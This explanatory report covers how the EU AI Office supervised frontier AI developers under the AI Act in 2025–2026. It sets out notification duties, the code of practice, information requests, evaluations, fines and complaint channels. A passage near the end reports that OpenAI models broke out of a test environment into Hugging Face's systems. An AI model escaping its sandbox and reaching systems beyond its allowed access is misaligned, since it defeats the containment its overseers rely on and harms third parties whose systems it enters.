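# How the EU AI Office supervised frontier AI developers, 2025–2026

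## What is the AI Office and what powers does it have?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Its powers come from the AI Act, a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has placed duties on these companies since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines.

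Most of the Act's provisions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or software that sorts job applications, and only a small part covers models. The Commission shares enforcement of the rules on AI systems with national authorities, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, describes as a hybrid. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The explanatory recitals of the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, restate that the Commission has "exclusive competence" over such models (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A national regulator that suspects a model developer of neglecting its duties cannot open its own case under these rules.

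The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The amended Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission (the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the text with the changes marked in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Some articles empower "the AI Office" (to start a dialogue, to evaluate a model) and others "the Commission" (to request information, to fine), but because of that definition, it makes little difference which one an article names.

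### Who counts as a provider

The duties fall on the provider of a model. In the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, this is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Companies based outside the EU, such as in California or China, are also providers if they offer a model in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there.

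A general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules apply to such a model even when its developer has built it into an AI system, or uses it only for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A business that fine-tunes somebody else's model (trains it further on its own data) becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. Otherwise thousands of firms that adapt existing models would have to produce the same paperwork as the original developers.

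### The two tiers of duty

Every provider owes the duties in Article 53. The Commission publishes the Act article by article on a website, the AI Act Service Desk, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four of them:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
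- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training-data summary is public. The technical documentation stays with the provider until the Office asks for it, so the power to request information, discussed below, is important even for routine supervision. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and information on usage under a free licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary.

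Providers of a model with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as examples.

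*Article 55*, in the online edition of the Act maintained by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", even if no one has asked them to. The article doesn't set a specific number of days for reporting.

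The July 2025 code of practice is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they meet these duties. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. More than 25 companies signed it, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*, which also mentions a lighter administrative burden for signatories. A provider that does not follow the code has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

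### The 10^25 threshold

A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses computation as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A cluster of chips performing 10^18 of these operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

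A provider can contest this presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, despite the computation that went into it.

The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in this class, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcement. The criteria the Commission lists include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. This power matters because, as training methods improve, a later model may reach the same capabilities with much less computation. For the same reason, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect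 the state of the art. In the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

The Office does not have to discover these models for itself. Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one.

### When the duties and the powers began

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers, applied from 2 August 2025. So did the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, the only article under which the Commission can fine a model provider. Articles 91 to 93, on information, evaluations and measures, are in Chapter IX and are not among the exceptions, so they, like Article 101, did not apply until 2 August 2026.

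For one year, providers had binding duties that the Commission could not enforce. Article 101 does not specify whether the Commission can later fine a provider for a breach committed during that year.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. A model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU, regardless of how many people use it now. Because a company can have models from before and after the cutoff, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to determine the date for each model separately and document their reasoning. The firm also notes that the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, did not change when model enforcement starts.

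| Date | What changed for general-purpose models |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can use Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

### Requesting information: Article 91

The Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges in which it questions a provider about its practices. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page of questions and answers, calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The formal powers are for cases in which the dialogues are not sufficient. The Act does not require this order, and the Office could send a formal request to a company it had never spoken to.

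The least intrusive formal power is the information request. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may demand the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. This second category is broad and could include internal test results or correspondence about an incident, if the Commission can tie them to a duty under the Act.

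A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they supply. The scientific panel can prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its tasks. The Commission may also receive leads through a confidential channel it has opened for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of a breach.

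Providers must answer every request for information under Article 91, which states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the power took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Omnibus gave the Office a separate power over AI systems, under which it can send either a "simple request", which the recipient has no obligation to answer, or a decision, which the recipient must obey.

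### Evaluating a model: Article 92

Article 92 lets the Office examine a model directly, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

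*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents the powers as a sequence designed to escalate from documents to evaluation to measures. A cautious regulator would proceed this way, but the AI Act does not always require it. An information request must have fallen short before the Office can evaluate a model for compliance, but no earlier request is needed to investigate a systemic risk. The Office doesn't need an alert from the panel either, because the Act introduces such alerts with the phrase "in particular". In an emergency, the Office could consult the Board and then go straight to evaluating the model.

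The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may request access through APIs (the interfaces through which outside software sends queries to a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets testers query the model as a customer's software would, perhaps with fewer filters, whereas deeper access lets them examine how the provider built and safeguarded it. The right to conduct such tests does not mean that the Office has the staff and equipment to do so.

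An implementing regulation, which is secondary legislation that fills in the details of the Act, sets the procedure for using these powers. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described a draft that covered access to model weights as well as APIs and source code. The final version covers the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the conduct of proceedings that may end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves took effect.

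Article 92 does not require prior approval, so a provider can release a model without waiting for the Office to test it, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models before their release in the region. Articles 91 to 93 also give the Office no right to enter a model provider's premises. The AI Omnibus did create a power of on-site inspection under different articles, but that power covers the AI systems that the Office supervises.

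### Dialogue, commitments and measures up to recall: Article 93

If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to fix it. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 deals with the EU representatives of foreign providers);
- implement measures to mitigate a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
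- restrict the availability of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but it leaves out Article 55, which contains the additional duties for the most capable models. If a provider repeatedly reports serious incidents too late, the Commission can fine it, since the power to fine covers any relevant provision of the Act. But on the wording of Article 93, it cannot simply request compliance with Article 55. It would have to evaluate the model and establish a serious concern about systemic risk, or else go straight to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Oddly, those last three measures carry no condition beyond being necessary and appropriate, even though they are the most drastic on the list. A provider facing one would surely argue that proportionality requires something milder first.

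Article 93 allows the Commission only to "request" action from a provider. It does not let the Commission take a model off the market itself, and headlines about Brussels blocking models overstate this power. A provider that fails to comply with a request risks a fine under Article 101, which for most companies will make a request hard to distinguish from an order. A very rich company could in principle refuse, keep selling, and contest the fine in court.

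The Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model, or measures. Unlike the technical compliance dialogues, the structured dialogue has a legal basis in the Act. If, during a dialogue before a request for measures under Article 93, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement.

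With such a settlement, the provider avoids a finding of breach and the Commission gets a change in behaviour without years of litigation. The weak point is enforcement if the provider later breaks its commitments. For AI systems, the Omnibus expressly lets the Office reopen a case and fine an operator that ignores its binding commitments, but Article 93 has no clause on reopening, and Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine. The Commission could perhaps treat the broken commitment as an infringement of the Act in general, or start again and request the same measure formally, but no court has ruled on the question.

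### Fines: Article 101

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine when a provider, intentionally or negligently, has done any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with an information request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

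A provider can therefore be fined for obstruction even if its model complies with every duty. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds.

That ceiling is €15 million or 3% of what the provider turned over worldwide in the financial year before, whichever is higher. For a provider with annual turnover T:

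maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that point, the fixed sum is the ceiling. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The percentage applies to providers with a higher turnover, so one with €40 billion faces a ceiling of €1.2 billion. Christoph puts the figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The calculation uses the provider's worldwide turnover from everything it sells and ignores profit, so a developer that loses money on every model faces the same ceiling as a profitable one with equal turnover. The percentage is twice as high under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

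These are maximums. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and respect proportionality, which should protect small developers, for whom €15 million may exceed a year's sales. It must also take into account commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The same passage refers to a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows until the company complies, but Article 101 does not give the Commission the power to impose one on a model provider. The Omnibus does give the Commission that power for AI systems.

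Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The implementing regulation adds rules on access to the file, confidential information and limitation periods. A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount and can cancel, reduce or increase it.

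## What did the AI Office do before it could impose penalties?

From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, the AI Office supervised model providers but could not compel them to do anything. It received notifications of new models and confidential information about how providers manage risk, talked informally with their technical staff, and prepared for its powers to begin. The rules on what providers had to send, and by when, are public, but little is known about what they sent because the Commission has described this work only in general terms.

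### Notifying the Commission of a new model

As a first step, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers of the largest models to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, usually by passing the 10^25 threshold. They must do so "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks can start earlier, when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the condition.

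The earlier date will usually apply. *Recital 112*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance and can work out how much computation it will need. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start a large run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. For example, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations on a cluster performing 10^18 per second would last about 347 days and cross the threshold after about 116. If the company knows on the first day that the run will cross the threshold, its notification is due by day 14, eleven months before training ends.

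Providers choose how to count computation. The Commission's guidelines suggest two methods, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware used. Computation used to generate synthetic training data (data that a program creates) counts towards the total if that data is not publicly accessible. A company that uses 9 × 10^24 operations for training and another 2 × 10^24 to produce private synthetic data therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It does not have to add the computation used to train the model that produced the data.

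The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for most companies will be little more than an estimate of computation. The Office learns from it that a large model is coming, but learns little about the model's dangers, because there may be no model to test yet. If the Commission discovers a model that a provider has failed to report, it may designate the model as one with systemic risk. This power is in the same chapter as the providers' duties, so the Commission already had it in August 2025, although it could not yet fine a provider that ignored the designation.

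A provider can contest the classification in its notification with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", such as evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission says that pointing to safety measures generally won't work. A model that would be dangerous without its filters stays in the class, because the Commission regards filters as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

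The additional duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and a provider that contests the classification must comply while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end that day. The Commission may also consider information that arrives after the notification, which is sensible because a company that notifies before training has no test results yet. When the evidence is uncertain, the Commission can also set conditions for a later reassessment.

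Models that the Commission has itself designated follow a slower procedure. The provider must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### The missing list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but sets no deadline for the first version. In late October 2026 the Commission's web page on the article linked to no list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one elsewhere. It also does not appear to have published the number of notifications or any decision accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments.

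The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, and a company could reasonably object to an entry that revealed a model still in training. That objection is much weaker for models already on sale. In July 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Their statement accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The examples were the chairs' own and not official classifications.

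Outside estimates of how many models the list should contain differ widely. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

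The Commission defines a model more broadly than the companies do, so counting releases would not give the number of models. According to its FAQ, all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run count as one model, even if the company sells a later version under a new name. The Commission says it chose this definition for legal certainty, because companies constantly alter their models after release and nobody has found a good boundary between a small change and a new model.

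This greatly affects the first year of supervision because older models have a longer deadline. If a company further trained a model it had released in early 2025 and launched the result as a new product in 2026, the product may still count as the old model and have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges this possibility and adds that settling the question may require technical details that are not public. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company had a duty to notify for a particular release that year, let alone whether it neglected that duty.

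### Safety frameworks and Model Reports

Every provider in the systemic-risk class must by law send the notification. The code of practice adds two documents that are more substantial, but only companies that signed its Safety and Security chapter had committed to sending them. In its FAQ, the Commission also asks other providers for "proactive reporting".

One of the documents is the Safety and Security Framework, a company's general plan for managing systemic risk across its models. In the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, the framework must describe:

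- the points during development at which the company will run quick tests, for example after a certain amount of training;
- the tiers into which it sorts each risk, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- its estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the process;
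- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

The estimates are perhaps the most valuable item for a regulator. A company may give them as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. If the AI Office received estimates from several companies, it could compare, for example, when each expected its models to become much more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

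The other document, the Model Report, covers a single model. Before release, a signatory identifies the systemic risks the model poses, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and mitigated the risks. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the Office receives the report before the company places the model on the market.

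| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Every provider of a model above the threshold | Two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the provider knows that it will |
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter | Confirmed within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter | Before release |

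Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that a model it plans to release on 1 September will exceed the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it has until 12 April to confirm its framework. A separate commitment requires it to notify the Office of the framework. The Model Report is due by the end of August. If the company moved the release up to 20 April, it would have to confirm the framework by 6 April, because confirmation is due four weeks after notification or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier.

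The Office does not have to approve either document, so a company can release its model once it has sent the report. Small and mid-sized companies may be exempt from some of the reporting.

The public sees neither the submissions nor any summary of them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act to information that signatories send to the Office. The Commission has confirmed that the Office "received information" from providers during the year, but it has not published how many frameworks or Model Reports arrived, who sent them or whether any were late.

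### The technical compliance dialogues

Much of the supervision took place in conversation. From August 2025 the Commission expected providers to "informally collaborate with the AI Office's technical staff", according to an announcement that Sorbonne University's AI centre (SCAI) reproduces as *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's FAQ describes the plan for the first year as "technical exchanges on working level", meaning talks between specialists rather than between executives and commissioners.

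The Commission wanted companies to carry out the duties it called straightforward, such as notifications, "without any further delay". It accepted that some companies could not fully implement the code's more complex measures by August 2025. If a company had not yet met all of the code's commitments, the Commission would assume good faith and help it catch up.

The European Commission also encouraged providers to talk to the Office while they were still training a model. This way, a company can learn of an objection while it can still easily change its tests or safeguards, and the Office can see how a model develops months before the Model Report is due.

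The Commission later called these exchanges technical compliance dialogues. They covered how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks, so they mainly concerned the few companies with the largest models. The Office used them both to check compliance and to answer the companies' questions. A company that describes a weakness in its testing more openly can get better advice, but it also discloses more to the body that will later be able to fine it.

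Besides the dialogues, informal contact included meetings of signatories in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the European Commission (described in the next section) and copyright queries from the Office (covered later with its formal requests). The Commission has not published which companies took part in the dialogues, how often they met, or any example of a change a company made as a result.

Two people with direct experience have described this period. One is Mätzler, a lawyer who founded Prighter, a firm that represents providers of general-purpose models. He calls the supervisory approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". He was in a position to know how the Office treated his clients, but he does not name them in that passage or indicate whether they include any of the companies with the most advanced models. He is also describing the Office's manner, so we can't learn from his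 remark whether the talks made any model safer.

In March 2026, an AI Office official gave a less comfortable account, which Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory training-data summary. The two accounts are compatible, because the Office could be friendly to everyone while the largest companies, which have the most lawyers and the most to lose from disclosure, held back.

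The dialogues continued after the Office's powers began and remain its preferred first step. The European Commission said on its AI Act website that the Office would continue and, "if anything, intensify" them after 2 August 2026, and that for a cooperative provider "nothing changes in August" in this respect. Before that date, a company that gave vague answers risked another meeting. Afterwards, the Office could also send it a formal request and fine it for a misleading reply.

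### Writing the rules for enforcement cases

While these talks went on, the Commission drafted the procedure it would follow if they failed. According to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, procedural rules for general-purpose models were among its priorities for 2026. It published a draft in March and, according to the law firm CMS (2026), took comments from 12 March to 9 April. PPC Land reported that the Commission planned to adopt the text in the second quarter. It adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) on 20 July, about three weeks after that target and thirteen days before it gained the powers that the rules govern.

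The rules first cover access to models. When the Commission demands access for an evaluation, its decision must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit. It can ask for the model's weights or the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for as much access as the provider gives its own employees. It can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, which would keep the provider from learning the tests. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must look at their contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous twelve months.

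A case that may end in a fine begins when the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission can use its other powers first, such as requesting documents or evaluating a model, and then decide whether there is a case. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the documents without redactions if they agree not to show them to their client. If the Commission concludes that there are no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision.

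The regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound at first sight. The measures may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

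This is stronger than the request that Article 93 of the Act allows, and it may be vulnerable in court. The regulation rests on two articles of the Act that deal with evaluations and fines, and a provider could argue that procedural rules cannot create a power to block a model if the Act does not grant one. The consequences for a provider that disobeys are also uncertain, because Article 101 does not mention interim measures among its grounds for a fine.

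The other provision partly fills Article 93's gap on broken commitments. It lets the Commission reopen a closed case if a provider breaks commitments that the Commission has made binding, if the provider's information turns out to have been misleading, or if the systemic risks change significantly. To impose a fine, the Commission would still have to prove one of the infringements in Article 101.

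The regulation also gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement is a continuing one, from the day it ends. A request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts this period. The informal dialogues are not on the list of steps that restart it, although the list is not exhaustive. In total, the period cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a case is before the Court of Justice.

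A five-year time limit would reach back to August 2025, but it would not settle whether the Commission may fine a company for conduct from before Article 101 applied. A company would have a serious argument that it may not. Fining a company for a continuing breach would be easier. If a provider should have published a training-data summary in October 2025 and still had not done so in October 2026, the Commission could base a fine solely on the months after 2 August 2026.

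### Channels for complaints, whistleblowers and developers

The Office also needed ways to hear about problems from people other than the providers. By the end of July 2026 it had launched three, which the European Commission presented in its press release on the start of enforcement:

- a complaint tool, with which any person or organisation can report a suspected breach by the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises;
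- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models;
- a channel for downstream providers, meaning businesses that build AI systems on somebody else's model, to report that model's provider.

The complaint tool covers only AI systems. A person who thinks a chatbot breaks the rules can use it if the Office supervises that chatbot, as it does when the same company made both the chatbot and its underlying model. A novelist who suspects that a training-data summary conceals the use of pirated books has a complaint about a model, so they cannot use any of the three channels unless they also work with the company or build products on its model. They could still write to the Office, but it has no procedure designed for people in their position.

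Downstream businesses have a stronger position. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains that they can invoke Articles 53 to 55, whose subjects include technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the new rules of procedure require the Commission to hear the business that complained before closing the case. These complaints may be useful for routine breaches, since a company that builds on a model will quickly notice when the documentation is missing or wrong.

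The whistleblower tool follows a July 2025 request from the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter for a dedicated channel with anonymous communication and the same rights that national channels give, such as set response times. In its announcement, the Commission promised secure reporting and confidential treatment but did not mention response times. Because the AI Office depends on companies to describe their own tests, a leak from an employee may be its only way to learn that a Model Report left something out. The Commission has not published how many reports it has received through any of the channels.

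Other preparations came late. The scientific panel first met only shortly before the press release, so it can't have played much part in supervision that year. The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. Stan (2026) reported on 28 July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit about to use the new powers had 36 people. A year earlier, the chairs had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit.

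### Were the duties only on paper?

Some observers treated the first year as a waiting period from the start. The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) said that the Office would supervise new models from August 2026, but did not mention the informal supervision that began immediately. In the same article, groups representing authors, artists and publishers called the rules ineffective because providers do not have to name specific datasets or web domains. They objected to what the rules require, which enforcement would not change.

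Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, made a more pointed criticism in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to 高. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. The break-in occurred before those powers took effect, but the duty to report serious incidents had already applied for almost a year. Benifei's complaint alone does not prove a breach of that duty. Later sections cover what OpenAI told the Office and whether the duty applied to such a case.

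The best evidence for the critics comes from inside the Office. In March 2026 its official complained that larger providers were hesitating even over the training-data summary, nearly eight months after the duty to publish one took effect. A missing summary is about the easiest breach to detect, because anyone can see whether a company has published it. If the Office could not get companies to comply fully with this duty, it is hard to be confident that they complied with the confidential ones, where only the Office would notice a gap. Some of the hesitation may have been lawful, because older models have until August 2027 to comply, but the official evidently thought the companies should have been doing more.

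The European Commission argues that dialogue improved providers' practices. It writes on its website that the Office held the dialogues "to improve their practices to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it. The first statement gives the purpose of the talks, but the Commission has not backed it with a result, such as a test that a company added or a release that it postponed. The second is evidence that companies took part. Anyone can check whether a company has signed the code, but only the Office can read the frameworks and reports needed to check whether the company is following it.

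Christoph views the period before enforcement more favourably, arguing that the collaborative phase "served its purpose" because the Office worked with companies and others on the code and the guidelines. But both texts date from July 2025, before the duties began, so they are little evidence of whether providers met those duties over the following year.

Successful dialogue may leave no public trace. If a company corrected a weak safeguard after a call with the Office, neither side would have much reason to announce it. But confidentiality is a poor reason not to publish totals, since the Commission could say how many notifications it had received, or how many companies had taken part in the dialogues, without revealing trade secrets. It also has a legal duty to publish the list of models.

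Providers did send the Office information, and some, at least among the smaller ones, did so readily. The criticism that the duties existed only on paper is therefore too strong, but it is close to the truth for large companies that preferred to say little. Until 2 August 2026, if such a company refused a request for a document, the Office could only repeat the request.

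## Did signing the code of practice change how a company was treated?

The Commission promised simpler supervision to companies that signed the July 2025 code of practice and told the others to expect more questions. By December 2026, little public sign of this difference had appeared. Meta, which refused to sign, faced no formal proceedings under the AI Act. The companies under the most visible pressure were OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed all three chapters. Signing did bring smaller advantages, including an easier way to prove compliance and access to a working group that the AI Office chairs.

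### The code's legal effect

Signing the code changes how a company can prove that it meets its duties, but not the duties themselves. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. A signatory can therefore show that it carries out the code's measures, while other companies must first argue that their own measures are good enough.

In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission says that providers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. To do so, a company has to follow the code as well as sign it, and the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on checking that signatories follow it. Breaking the code is not in itself a ground for a fine under Article 101, so the Commission would have to prove an infringement of the Act. A signatory that ignores a measure can no longer rely on the code for the corresponding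 duty and must show by other means that it complied.

A company can leave out a chapter, but then it loses the benefit of the code for the duties in that chapter. It can also withdraw its signature at any time. Signing has no deadline, so a company that refused in 2025 could still join. The Office plans to review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version.

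The promise of good faith eased the first year of supervision, but it was hedged. If a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken. The Commission gave the example of the code's cybersecurity measures, which take time to install. It set no end date for this leniency.

The European Commission also promised signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden" when it invited companies to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) went further, reporting in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The claim about fines has a basis in Article 101, which requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The Commission has not yet fined a model provider, so the effect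 of signing on the size of a fine is still unknown.

Companies that don't sign the code must report their measures to the Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. It also warns that these companies may receive more information requests and more demands for access to their models throughout the models' lives. It says the Office will understand less about how they comply and so will need more detail, including about changes they make to a model after release.

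A gap analysis uses the code as the standard even for companies that reject it. Mätzler infers from the first formal requests that the Office expected providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". A company that has not signed must comply with the Act, not the chapters. But if the code goes further than the Act, refusing to sign does not fully free the company from the extra measures, because it may still have to explain to its regulator why it left them out.

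### Who signed, and which names disappeared

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the whole code. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it hoped the code would help Europeans get access to good AI tools, but it remained concerned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". Meta made much the same complaint and refused to sign, so we can infer little from a signature about whether a company agrees with the rules.

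Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta declined, but the prospect of extra requests was obviously meant as an incentive. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI, an American signatory, had explained how its safety, security and transparency work followed the code.

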